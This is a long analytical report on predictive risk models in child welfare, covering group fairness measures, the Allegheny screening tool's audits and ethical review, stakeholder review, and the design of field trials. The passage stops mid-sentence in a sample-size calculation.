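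Topic modeling can detect that a note is about visits, but it can't reliably distinguish "the mother missed three visits" from "the agency canceled three visits". A large language model can make that distinction, so developers could have one answer fixed questions about each note, such as who canceled, and use the answers as ordinary predictors. That would keep the final model simple and let staff check the answers against the text.

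The language model should be given only notes that existed on the prediction date. Developers have to go by when a note was entered, not the date of the visit, because caseworkers often write up a visit days later. The model's training data may also include news stories about a child's death, which could let it recognize the case in old records. Removing names helps, but the only complete protection is to test on cases that are newer than the language model. Developers can then compare the best model with and without the notes on the same later cases, to see whether the extra predictors change which families it flags.

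## Measuring fairness between groups

An agency has to decide what counts as fair before it can weigh a model's precision against its fairness. Developers commonly use about half a dozen measures of fairness, and the arithmetic behind them means that even a well-built model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Why the measures conflict

In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, the model flags 200 and the event happens in 100. Suppose half of the reports concern group A and half group B, and the recorded rate of the event is 12 percent in group A and 8 percent in group B.

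| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 500 | 500 |
| Event happens | 60 | 40 |
| Flagged | 140 | 60 |
| Correct flags | 42 | 18 |
| Wrong flags | 98 | 42 |
| Missed events | 18 | 22 |

The model is equally well calibrated for both groups. In each group, the event follows 30 percent of flagged reports (42 of 140 and 18 of 60) and 5 percent of unflagged reports (18 of 360 and 22 of 440), so a screener can interpret a flag the same way for families in either group.

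The error rates differ widely between the groups, though. Among cases where the event doesn't happen, the model flags 22 percent in group A and 9 percent in group B. Among cases where it does happen, the model misses 30 percent in group A and 55 percent in group B. A parent in group A could accurately cite these figures when complaining of needless suspicion, and so could an advocate who complains that children in group B are being overlooked.

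Now suppose a model had equal error rates, missing 40 percent of events and wrongly flagging about 16 percent of the other reports in each group. It would flag 104 reports in group A, 36 of them correctly, and 96 in group B, 24 of them correctly. Its flags would be right about 35 percent of the time in group A and 25 percent in group B.

The conflict follows from the definitions. If p is the share of a group's reports in which the event happens, and v is the precision of the flag, then

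false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × recall

For group A in the first model, the false positive rate is 0.12/0.88 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.7, or 22 percent. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates (p), their false positive rates have to differ unless every flag is correct. A score with 20 values is slightly less constrained than a yes-or-no flag. If it is calibrated for both groups, its error rates can match between them at one threshold but not at every threshold.

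The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The false negative rate was roughly twice as high for White defendants. Precision was similar for both groups, as Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues recount in *Case Study* (2020).

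### The fairness tree

Chor and colleagues choose among the measures using a "fairness tree", a diagram that two of them had developed in earlier work. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani explain its reasoning in *Bias and Fairness*. The tree starts with whether the agency's action punishes people or helps them. The harm comes from wrongly flagging people for a punishment, such as jail, or from missing people who need help, such as food aid.

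Users of the tree then choose whom to compare: everyone in each group, only those the agency acted on or passed over, or only those who did or didn't need the action. The table shows how the six resulting measures apply to the first model above.

| Type of action | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 20% | 8% |
| Punitive | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 70% | 70% |
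| Punitive | Wrong flags, as a share of cases without the event (false positive rate) | 22% | 9% |
| Assistive | Missed events, as a share of the whole group | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Assistive | Missed events, as a share of unflagged cases (false omission rate) | 5% | 5% |
| Assistive | Missed events, as a share of all events (false negative rate) | 30% | 55% |

Two of the measures show no difference between the groups, two show group A worse off, and two show group B worse off.

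The number of people a program can reach also matters. In the project that Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues describe, the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare individual social service plans for people likely to face new misdemeanor cases. It could prepare 150, but 18,374 people had a new case or jail booking within six months. Any list of 150 misses more than 99 percent of every group, so the ratio between two groups' false negative rates is always close to 1. The gap is much easier to see in recall, which was 0.66 percent for White people and 0.81 percent for the best-served group. For small programs that help people, the tree therefore leads to recall.

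The tree is meant to structure a discussion rather than settle it. People affected by a model have their own ideas of fairness, and *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) set out to collect them.

### Whether a flag protects or intrudes

Chor and colleagues compare false negative rates by race and administrative region for hotline screening, and recall for case closing. The two comparisons are equivalent because a ten-point gap in recall is also a ten-point gap in the false negative rate. Both measures come from the assistive side of the tree. They reflect how many children in danger the model misses, but not how many families it flags wrongly.

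That choice treats an investigation as protection, which is reasonable if the main fear is that the agency will overlook some groups of children. But an investigation can also lead to a child's removal, and even one that finds nothing is intrusive. Elsewhere in the paper, Chor and colleagues call a child welfare decision punitive when it may deprive a child of growing up with their family. They also say that measures of false positives may matter where wrong flags fall mostly on some groups, and mention the concern that agencies disproportionately investigate Black and Brown families.

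Equal recall is harder to defend as a measure of fairness at case closing, where a wrong flag may keep a child in foster care who could have gone home safely. An agency that flagged every child and sent none home would have a recall of 100 percent in every group, but it would badly harm the children who could have gone home.

An agency can't calculate a false negative rate for substantiation at the hotline because of selective labels. The false positive rate is also unreliable because some unsubstantiated reports are true. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani suggest measuring wrong flags as a share of the whole group when it is unclear who needed the action.

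An agency that counts both errors as harms should publish both error rates for every group. It can also add the harms together, using the same weights it used to set its threshold. If missing a child is as bad as nine needless investigations, the errors in group A are as harmful as 98 + 9 × 18 = 260 needless investigations, and those in group B as 42 + 9 × 22 = 240. At a ratio of four to one, the totals are 170 and 130. Group B fares worse only if missing a child is more than 14 times as bad as a needless investigation. People who disagree about which group fares worse may therefore be disagreeing about how bad each error is.

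All of these rates are calculated from reports, so they leave out differences in who gets reported. Suppose the county has 10,000 children in group A and 40,000 in group B. The 98 wrong flags in group A are then 9.8 per 1,000 children, and the 42 in group B are about 1 per 1,000. The false positive rates differ by a factor of about 2.4, but a child in group A is more than nine times as likely to be in a wrongly flagged report. An agency worried about intrusion should also publish the number of wrong flags per 1,000 children in each group.

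Comparing regions can reveal other problems, such as an office that links records badly or has few aftercare services. But the groups soon become small, especially at closing. An agency with 40 exits a month and a re-entry rate of 20 percent has about 96 re-entries a year. Dividing them between two racial groups in each of four regions leaves an average of 12 per group. In a group of that size, correctly flagging one more child raises recall by about eight percentage points.

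### What the Allegheny model did

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed published test of how a hotline model performs by race. The researchers, who had helped to build the Allegheny tool, compared a copy of its first placement model with a random forest on 14,417 records of screened-in children that neither model had trained on.

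The copy was poorly calibrated at the top of the scale. Fifty percent of Black children who scored 20 were later placed outside the home, compared with 30 percent of White children with the same score. A White child with a score of 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child with a score of 18. Judged by recorded placements, the copy overstated risk for White children relative to Black children, the opposite of what many critics of these tools fear. The random forest also had gaps at high scores, but its gaps at low scores were smaller than the copy's.

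At the threshold for the highest-risk quarter of cases, the copy's false positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children than for other groups. The researchers point out that an investigation can be justified even if no placement follows, so not all of these flags were mistakes. They also note that placement rates differed by race, so narrowing one gap would worsen another measure.

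These figures describe the score, but staff may act on it differently for different families. Saxena and colleagues cite a study in which workers' overrides reduced the racial bias in the Allegheny tool's predicted decisions.

### Equal results from a biased label

Every measure so far treats the recorded outcome as true. Suppose 40 children in each group of the example are really in danger, and the other 20 recorded events in group A are unnecessary removals, because the agency removes children from that group more readily. If the model flags 70 percent of the children in danger and 70 percent of those removed unnecessarily, only 28 of its 140 flags in group A concern a child in danger. Flags are then correct 20 percent of the time in group A and 30 percent in group B, although the agency's records show 30 percent for both.

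More accurate prediction would not correct bias in an agency's removal decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that always correctly predicts which children will be placed outside the home. It would make no errors, so it would pass every test in the fairness tree. But if the agency removes some groups' children too readily, the oracle would predict those removals correctly too.

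This affects how an agency should respond to the 50 and 30 percent placement rates. The researchers said they might recalibrate the scores within each racial group, which would raise Black children's scores at the top of the scale relative to White children's. That makes sense if a placement indicates the same level of danger in both groups, but if staff and judges remove Black children more readily, recalibration would build their bias into the score. The hospital comparison is a reason for caution because it found a weaker link between high scores and injuries among Black children, although it tested a different version of the model.

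Bias can also build up over time. If an agency investigates one group more often, it collects more records on that group, which can raise the group's scores and lead to more investigations. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023), in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, warn that this cycle could worsen the over-representation of Māori children in New Zealand's child welfare system. According to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, caseworkers' impressions of risk also vary with the race and gender of both the worker and the family, and a model that uses caseworkers' records may amplify this bias.

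An agency can't detect a biased label from fairness measures alone. It needs outside evidence, such as injury records or the findings of reviewers who examine removals without knowing the family's race.

### Leaving race out

Chor and colleagues call it a misconception that removing race from the predictors makes a model fair. Other predictors, such as poverty or the number of earlier reports, can carry much of the same information. A model without race could still screen in more families from mostly Black neighborhoods, where poverty comes with closer surveillance. Citing a 2021 comparison of bias-reduction methods by Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, Chor and colleagues say that leaving race out can make a model less fair as easily as more fair, or change nothing.

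Leaving group membership out of a model could make its predictions less fair. If neighbors and teachers report group A more readily than group B, a child with three earlier reports might have a 20 percent chance of being in danger in group A and a 30 percent chance in group B. A model without group membership as an input would estimate about 25 percent for both children, which is too high for the child in group A. Including it could let the model give less weight to reports about group A.

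Including race as a predictor could make a model less fair if the label is biased. If the agency removes group A children from their homes too readily, a model that includes race can learn this pattern and raise the score of every child in the group. Whether including race helps therefore depends on whether the bias is mainly in the predictors or in the label, and an agency often doesn't know which. After an ethical review, the Allegheny project decided to allow race as a predictor only if it substantially improved predictions.

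An agency needs to keep race in its data to calculate any of the fairness measures by race. It should also check how staff record race. Chouldechova and colleagues had to treat "unknown" as a separate group, and the model ranked those children noticeably differently from the rest.

### Adjusting the results

If a gap remains, developers can set a different threshold for each group. To equalize recall, they sort each group's past cases by score and calculate the share of that group's events they would catch at each point on the list. They then move down all the lists together, keeping the shares equal, until the total number of cases selected reaches what the agency can handle. In the example, this would mean raising the threshold for group A and lowering it for group B until recall was about the same in both.

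In Los Angeles, equalizing recall while keeping the list at 150 people cut precision from 72.7 to 70.7 percent, or about three fewer correct picks. The office could instead have equalized recall by keeping everyone on the original list and expanding it to 218 people. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues also proposed a version that gave higher recall to groups with higher rates of return to the justice system, so that more help would go where the need was greatest. At a hotline, the same rule would send more investigators to the groups that already have the most recorded events.

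Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested group thresholds in four more settings: mental health outreach to people released from jail in Kansas, housing inspections in California, help for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and a hypothetical program to help teachers raise money for their classrooms. Before the adjustment, recall was at least 50 percent higher for the favored group in every setting, and the gap reached 250 percent among the students. The thresholds greatly reduced these gaps on later data and changed precision by no more than one percentage point.

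Those results are encouraging, but all four programs offered help or protection, and none involved child welfare. They also had few places, and in El Salvador the list covered only about 3 percent of students. With so few places, many people in need fall just above and just below the threshold, so swapping some for others reduces precision only slightly. The researchers expect larger losses when a program reaches further down the list, or when the predictors work less well for some groups. A hotline that screens in nearly half of its reports reaches much further down, and it has little data on families it has never dealt with.

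More complicated methods didn't do better. In the Kansas data, choosing the best model separately for each group was less effective at equalizing recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11 percent of the population. When a group is small, a model often appears best only by chance, so small counties could have the same problem. *Aequitas* (2018), a paper on an open-source tool for auditing models, also cites a comparison that found fairness methods might be more brittle than researchers had thought.

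The evidence from child welfare mostly compares whole models rather than thresholds, but it also suggests that a model can be fairer without losing much accuracy. In the 2018 Allegheny test, the random forest was more accurate than the copy and, on some measures, fairer. LASSO, which the county chose for version 2, had the smallest racial differences, and its AUC was no lower.

Group thresholds treat two families with the same estimated risk differently, a drawback that precision doesn't measure. If the groups are racial, this may also be illegal. Some legal scholars have suggested that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court ruling on employment, might prohibit such adjustments. Others think the problem in that case was taking back a benefit already awarded, so an adjustment that affects only future decisions would be allowed. In 2023, after that debate, the Court ruled against race-conscious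 university admissions. An agency would need legal advice before setting thresholds by race. It is usually better to start by improving the records or choosing a better label, because neither requires different rules for different families.

### Poverty and disability

Chouldechova and colleagues ran similar tests by poverty status and sex and found no strong sign of bias in predictions of placement. The result for poverty is only partly reassuring. If a family loses its housing and the agency removes the children as a result, a model can pass the test by correctly predicting the removal from signs of poverty, even though the family may have needed rent money instead.

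Poorer families also leave more records. The data for the 2018 models included public welfare and behavioral health services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the Allegheny tool, raises the concern that relying on past contact with public services could disadvantage people who asked for help. To check for this, an agency could compare error rates for families with and without a history of public benefits. It could also see whether, among families with similar reports, those with more service records get higher scores.

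The 2018 paper does not report testing the model for fairness by disability, although a parent's behavioral health records may reveal a disability. Fairness by disability is also harder to test than fairness by race, because the comparison group of parents without disabilities would include disabled parents who pay for treatment privately. An agency could train the model with and without the behavioral health predictors and see whose flags change. It could also have reviewers judge whether the score reflects danger or only the use of services in a sample of flagged cases involving a parent or child with a known disability. If there are few such cases, this review may be more informative than an error rate.

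### The 2026 federal grant terms

Agencies with one of the 2026 federal grants have to consider how they pay for this work. To the extent the law and court orders permit, the Children's Bureau's funding notice bars recipients from spending the money on "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" activities. These include related research, activities that discriminate by race, sex or other protected traits, and efforts that promote a "discriminatory equity ideology". The bureau also considers compliance with the restriction when it selects recipients.

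The same notice requires applicants to describe their experience with "ethical and equity considerations in predictive analytics", including bias mitigation, and reviewers score applicants partly on that experience.

The notice doesn't prohibit an agency from measuring a model's errors by race, disability or any other trait. It restricts only the use of grant funds. But it doesn't define research related to diversity and equity, so it's unclear whether an audit by group would count. A recipient that wants to use the grant for such an audit should ask the bureau for a written answer, or pay for it with other money. Setting different thresholds by race is more likely to conflict with the terms than measuring results by race, because the terms include a clause on activities that discriminate.

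## Review by staff, families and outside experts

A county can't decide from error rates whether removal is the right outcome to predict or how many needless visits to accept. Chor and colleagues leave such questions to consultation in every phase, but they say more about whom to consult than about what happens when those people object.

### What reviewers can change in each phase

In Phase I, Chor and colleagues would ask hotline staff and caseworkers to describe current problems, and ask managers to work out which policies a model would change. Families should have a chance to say how a score might affect them. Advocacy organizations can help because they know what to ask, such as when the agency may use a score against a parent.

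Reviewers have the most influence in this phase because nobody has built anything yet. Allegheny's team decided early on to score children when somebody reports them to the hotline rather than at birth. That choice excluded families nobody had reported, which limited the model's reach more than any later adjustment could have.

In Phase II, Chor and colleagues expect stakeholders to weigh accuracy, fairness and ease of explanation when the agency chooses among the final models. But for both hotline screening and case closing, their appendix mentions only staff as people to engage at this stage. Parents could contribute too, and they wouldn't need to follow the mathematics if the agency presented results as counts of families wrongly flagged and children missed.

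The Phase III review covers the trial plan, the training, and what a family can do about a mistake. Chor and colleagues want caseworkers to be able to criticize the model "without repercussions", which matters most where supervisors favored buying the model.

| | What reviewers examine | Who should take part | What they should be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | The decision, the likely harms and the data sources | Staff, managers, parents and young people who know the system, advocates, lawyers | The purpose, the data sources, and whether the project goes ahead |
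| Phase II | The outcome label, the predictors, the cost of each error and the finalists' results | Staff, families, and researchers who didn't build the model | Any of these, including the choice of finalist |
| Phase III | The trial plan, the training and what the agency tells families | Staff who will use the score, families, and people who know how to run trials | The trial design, the training and the routes of complaint |

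The last column goes further than the framework, which asks for feedback but gives nobody outside the agency the power to refuse.

### Reading the files

The most concrete review task comes near the end of Phase II. For the hotline, Chor and colleagues have intake staff and investigators read the files of the highest-scoring children and check that the scores match their own assessments of risk.

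Reading only those files would be a weak test. Suppose reviewers read 20 top-scoring files and call 16 of them high-risk. That looks like good agreement, but the same people might have said the same of 12 out of 20 files picked at random. A better sample mixes several kinds of file:

| Files | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | Wrong matches, double counting, and dangers that have passed |
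| Reports on which two finalists disagree | Which model has better reasons for its flags |
| A random selection of other reports | How readily reviewers call any family high-risk |
| Low scores followed by serious harm | What the model misses |

The agency should shuffle the files and hide the scores and outcomes. Each file should contain only what staff knew when the call came in. Two people should read each file separately, rate the risk and write down the facts behind their rating before seeing the score.

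Reading case files is a good way to find faults that no accuracy measure would reveal. A reviewer may notice that a father's jail record belongs to another man with the same name, or that three earlier reports came from three teachers who called about the same bruise. A file may also show that the partner whose violence led to most of the old reports has since moved abroad.

Small samples can easily miss faults such as wrong matches. If a wrong match affects 5 percent of top-scoring reports, the chance that a sample of 20 files contains no example is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. With 60 files, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

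To find files from cases that ended badly, an agency can start with the reviews it already holds after a tragedy. Erin Dalton, Allegheny's director, told WITF (2021) that the county reviews serious cases with many stakeholders and often finds an earlier call it had screened out. Reviewers who know a child was later hurt will tend to read ordinary details as warning signs, so the agency should mix these files with files from similar cases that ended well.

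The main weakness of case reading is that reviewers may approve whatever matches their habits. If screeners have always treated a parent's old jail record as alarming, a model that raises the risk score for such a record will look sensible to them. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, since the score may reflect something that staff overlook. If an agency wants a model because its screeners are inconsistent, it can't treat their approval as proof that the model works.

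Some reviewers should come from outside the agency, such as investigators from another county or a lawyer who represents parents. It also helps to remove names, race and addresses from the files. Reviewers' written reasons matter more than their rate of agreement, especially when they identify a fault that developers can fix, such as "the model counted one incident three times," rather than a general impression such as "this feels about right."

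For case closing, Chor and colleagues have caseworkers and discharge program staff look at the children with the highest re-entry scores and judge whether existing services can meet their needs. Suppose 12 of the 30 highest-scoring children have a parent who needs residential drug treatment, and the county has four places. Reviewers would then know before launch that the county is eight places short, a problem the model can't fix.

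This check tests the services more than the score. A poor model could pass it in a county with plenty of aftercare, so reviewers should also judge whether each child's score makes sense. Because the re-entry label doesn't capture cases that close too late, reviewers should read some files of low-scoring children still in care and ask why they haven't left.

### What parents and workers said

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues tested a way to draw out people's views on fairness. They interviewed 12 people by video for about 90 minutes each. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents. Participants explored synthetic cases based on Allegheny's data and discussed what seemed fair.

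The researchers asked about five traits, including the family's race and the child's age. Participants wanted equal error rates between groups in 67 percent of their answers, equal rates of high-risk predictions in 43 percent, and the trait left out of the model in 42 percent. They split six to six over whether to leave out race. One feared that including it would introduce racism, and another wanted it included to counteract racial bias.

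The 12 participants disagreed even more about individual children. They compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child, if either, should have priority. All 12 gave the same answer for only one pair, choosing the child with the more serious allegation. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six put the younger child first and five wanted equal treatment.

The percentages are weak evidence of what parents in general think, because the sample is tiny and, for ethical reasons, the researchers didn't interview parents who had dealt with Allegheny's child welfare system. Participants also understood the questions differently. Some took "should the rates be equal?" to mean that equality would be a good sign, and others took it to mean that the agency should force the rates to match.

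The interviews are more useful as a guide to running a review. Participants found it hard to compare cases that differed in many ways at once, and some filled gaps in a file by imagining a story. Reviewers of real files will probably do the same, which is another reason to have them list the facts they relied on.

Participants agreed that the type of allegation was among the most important facts in a case, but version 1 of the Allegheny tool left out the caller's allegations. One participant noted that public assistance could mean that a family is struggling or that it is getting help, so a model that records only whether a family receives assistance doesn't distinguish between the two.

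*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, a 2019 study by Anna Brown and colleagues, looked at the views of affected communities. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses of algorithms, but worried about bias and wanted a person to stay involved in decisions. Two of the study's five authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped build the Allegheny tool, so an agency shouldn't treat the favorable findings as neutral. The study still suggests asking people about one specific use, because someone who accepts a model for offering services may reject one for sending investigators.

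### Allegheny's ethical review

Before launching its tool in 2016, Allegheny commissioned an ethical analysis from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley. The county calls the review independent. Dare worked at the same university as Irene de Haan, a member of the development team, and had already argued in a 2013 report for New Zealand's government that accurate predictive models could meet the ethical standards for screening programs.

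In the analysis, which Allegheny County published with its own response, Dare and Gambrill compare the tool with existing practice, not with a perfect system. Screeners already make mistakes and draw conclusions from a family's poverty, so they ask whether the tool would make things better or worse. They accept that families can't meaningfully consent to this use of their data, but think it matters that the county scores a family only after a call and that a diligent screener could in principle have found the same information.

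Dare and Gambrill take racial bias in the data seriously and compare it with bias in police stops. If officers stop young Black men more often, a model trained on those stops will recommend stopping more of them. Dare and Gambrill think the hotline differs because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and an offer of help. That argument depends on whether an investigation helps, and a parent who fears losing a child may not see it as help.

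The ethics reviewers concluded that using the tool would be ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. Their argument relies heavily on accuracy, and they state that predictive models make fewer errors than even very good professionals. But version 1 predicted removals and further reports, and a model can predict those outcomes better than screeners do without being better at finding children in danger.

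The county accepted most of the recommendations, though not all of them:

| Dare and Gambrill's recommendation | The county's response |
|---|---|
| Write protocols for using information about relatives who are not the main concern of the call | Said consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, since screeners could already see the data |
| Train staff on wrong scores and on the habit of seeking evidence that confirms a first impression | Gave three hours of training, with discussion of realistic cases |
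| Limit who sees the score | Restricted it to trained workers with a direct need for it |
| Keep monitoring the tool | Hired two outside evaluators and planned to recheck the model within a year |
| Provide effective services and enough resources | Agreed that services matter, but said its immediate concern was choosing whom to investigate |

The first answer is incomplete because a screener who could look up an uncle's treatment history might rarely have done so, whereas the model can use such records on every call.

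The county's response on field screens, in which staff gather more information before deciding, is also puzzling. Field screens were then compulsory for every reported child under seven, and the reviewers drew attention to the developers' finding that this seemed to reduce racial disparities in screening. The county then lowered the age limit for compulsory screens and gave staff more freedom to order them at any age. Fewer children would be screened automatically, so the benefit would depend on staff choosing to order the screens.

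Allegheny County DHS still says on its website that Dare and Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it improved accuracy, but doesn't mention their conditions. They reviewed the planned design of version 1, before anyone had used it. Version 2 has a different outcome label and different predictors, and changes that large are a good reason for an agency to repeat its review.

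### The ACLU's critique

*The Devil is in the Details*, published in 2023 by the American Civil Liberties Union and its co-authors, is the most detailed outside audit. It argues that developers make policy when they choose predictors or decide how to display a score, even if they regard the choice as technical. It cites a footnote in which the developers of version 1 called their cutoff for keeping predictors "rather arbitrary". That cutoff could have decided whether a parent's mental health history counted against the family.

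The audit focused on a slightly updated form of version 2 and first examined the rule that the highest-scoring child sets the score for the whole report. If a report is about a 5-year-old who scores 5, and the child's siblings score 10 and 18, the screener sees a high-risk family, although the child the caller was worried about has a low score. Under the county's rule, the tool would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The number of children didn't explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

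The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation records. At least one person had such a record in 27 percent of reports on Black households and 9 percent of reports on other households. Separately, the auditors left out every predictor that records whether someone has *ever* been in a system such as the county jail. A parent cannot change such a predictor, however long ago the jail stay was. Each change lowered the AUC, the developers' own measure, from 0.739 to 0.737.

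The auditors found that, among people whose data were otherwise identical, those whose alleged perpetrator had a record of using behavioral health services scored up to three points higher on the 20-point scale. Removing the behavioral health data barely changed the AUC.

The central argument is convincing. When two models are about equally accurate but treat families differently, someone has to choose between them based on values. The figures are less conclusive about which choice is right, because a small change in AUC can hide a larger change in accuracy among the highest scores. A better test would compare the precision and recall of the high-risk flag with and without each group of predictors.

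Removing predictors also reduced racial disparity less than the critique might suggest. In reports with records on five or more people, the tool would have recommended screening in 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the "ever" predictors, the gap was 15.6 points. A better choice of predictors wouldn't satisfy the ACLU and its co-authors, since they question the use of these tools altogether.

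The auditors asked the county for comment twice, in January and February 2023, and had received none when the paper came out. In a statement to reporters that January, the county said it was "not aware of any concerns" about the disability-related variables from earlier evaluations or community feedback, and that it had used them because they can help predict removal (Fortune, 2023). The ACLU's retraining, however, suggests that the behavioral health data add very little. According to ABC 17 News, when reporters later raised the ACLU's findings, a county spokesman didn't answer their detailed questions.

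Before the audit, the county had defended the tool in more general terms. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that officials said workers can always override it. Dalton argued that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information. That is a fair point about screening without a model. The ability to override is a weaker answer to the ACLU, because screeners don't see the exact values behind a score and can't easily tell when an old jail record has raised it.

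Allegheny County deserves credit for giving the ACLU the past records, model weights and three months of live data that made the audit possible. In a response to reviews of a separate model, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) said that anyone could ask for the screening tool's weights. Illinois bought a secret model, so nobody could have audited it in the same way.

### Advice and the power to stop

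Some people want other changes instead of a better model. In the 2022 study that argued for alternatives to prediction, affected community members and others who deal with the Allegheny tool raised concerns about racial bias. According to the ACLU paper's summary, they proposed better hiring and training of workers, changes to state law, and a different relationship between the agency and the community. A review that covers only which predictors to keep would miss these proposals.

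Allegheny consulted the public and outside experts by holding community meetings before launch, commissioning the ethical analysis and responding to it publicly. The county had hired its developers in 2014, and the ethicists reviewed papers that those developers wrote in early 2016, a few months before launch. The ethicists could make recommendations, but the county decided which ones to follow.

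Public opposition can stop a project even without a formal veto. Cheng and colleagues describe a plan to reschedule school start times in Boston, meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. The plan did not account for the burden on parents with children at several schools, especially poorer parents with inflexible jobs, and the city never adopted it because it lacked support. Those parents could all see the proposed times, but families scored by a hotline model may not know the model exists, so an agency can't count on public opposition to reveal a bad design.

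There are good reasons not to give a small panel an absolute veto. The agency remains legally responsible for children's safety, the panel may not represent the families most affected, and young children can't take part. Cheng and colleagues' interviews also suggest that members would often disagree. A workable compromise is to let the panel halt the project until elected officials vote in public. The panel would need its own technical adviser and the right to publish its objections.

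The agency should also write down in advance which results would end the project, such as finalist models that barely beat a simple rule, or reviewers finding many wrong matches when they read cases. Otherwise, after two years of work and a signed contract, almost any result can look good enough to continue.

Applicants in the 2026 federal grant competition got credit for experience with ethics and equity, but that experience doesn't give families a say in the projects. The recipients have just started, so they can still decide who will have the authority to stop their projects.

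## Field trials at the hotline

Once reviewers accept a finalist, the agency still needs to find out whether its predictions hold for new reports in the live system, and whether showing scores to staff improves their decisions and makes children safer, before relying on it. Even an accurate model can fail to improve decisions or safety, because staff may ignore its scores or already know most of the information behind them.

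### Running the model silently

An agency can answer the first question without changing how anyone works. In a silent run, it scores each report as it arrives, hides the scores from staff, and later compares them with what happened. The developers of Allegheny's eviction model did this with their list of 100 tenants.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports a month and the model flags 200 of them. In past data, another report followed within three months in 30 percent of flagged cases. Over three months of silent running, the model would flag 600 reports, and the county should expect another report to follow in about 180 of those cases. Chance could easily move the precision to anywhere between 26 and 34 percent. If it is 22 percent, the live data probably differ from the historical data, and the developers need to find out how.

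A model with a two-year label, like Allegheny's, would take more than two years to check fully. The agency can get an early warning by comparing the number of removals in the first three months after each report with the number over the same span in the test data.

A silent run also exposes technical faults. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes several in a Colorado county. New reports took 12 to 14 hours to reach the state system that calculated the scores. The county couldn't score 9 percent of calls, because they came in outside standard hours or needed an emergency response. Workers also tried and failed to look up scores for 11 percent of the children whose scores they were supposed to see.

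Developers can also recalculate each report's score a month later. If the score has changed, staff have probably filled in or overwritten a field since the call, so the historical data may contain leakage.

The period before screeners see the scores is the agency's last chance to test predictions that haven't influenced anyone. After that, a high score may lead screeners to send help that prevents the predicted event, which makes the model look less accurate, or to open an investigation that leads to a removal, which makes it look more accurate.

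The agency should decide in advance what to do about very high scores on reports that staff screen out. If a supervisor steps in, the run no longer reflects normal practice. If nobody does and a child is badly hurt, the agency will have to explain why it ignored its own model. A short run limits the problem, and three to six months is enough for the checks above.

### Comparing decisions with and without the score

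The simplest way to introduce scores is to pilot them in one office. A pilot shows whether the display works and how much time it takes to use, but it is a weak test of how the scores affect children. The office may have an unusually enthusiastic manager, or a child's death in the area may make everyone more cautious for a few months.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group removes some of these problems. Suppose the share of reports followed by another report within six months changes like this:

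| | Before the pilot | During the pilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot office | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| Other offices | 22% | 20% | −2 points |

The pilot office improved by three points, but the others improved by two without seeing any scores, so the estimated effect of the scores is a one-point improvement. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the scores the pilot office would have changed by as much as the others. Earlier data can show whether the offices' results used to rise and fall together, but not whether they would have continued to.

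Randomization makes that assumption unnecessary. A computer randomly selects which reports come with a score, so apart from the scores, the two groups differ only by chance. Random assignment is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the scores help, since families in the control group get the same screening as before.

The agency can randomize by report or by family. Randomizing each report separately is simple, but many families are reported more than once. If each report has a 50 percent chance of showing a score, there is an 87.5 percent chance that staff will see the score of a family with three reports at least once. This makes the scored and unscored groups less distinct. The agency can avoid this by assigning each family to a group once and keeping it there for the whole trial.

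A screener who sees scores for half of the families may also start reading old records more carefully for all of them, which would help the control group and make the scores look less useful than they are. Randomizing whole teams reduces this risk if their members stay the same, but there are far fewer teams than families to compare.

### How many reports a trial needs

Suppose 20 percent of reports currently lead to another report within six months, and the agency wants its trial to detect a fall to 18 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of reports needed in each group is then

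n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance. In this example,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004 = 6,029

The agency therefore needs about 6,000 reports in each group, or 12,000 in total. To detect a fall of only one point, it would need about 24,600 in each group.

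The formula treats every report as independent, but siblings share a home, and one family may account for several reports. Ten reports on the same family contain less information than ten on different families. To allow for this clustering, the agency multiplies n by

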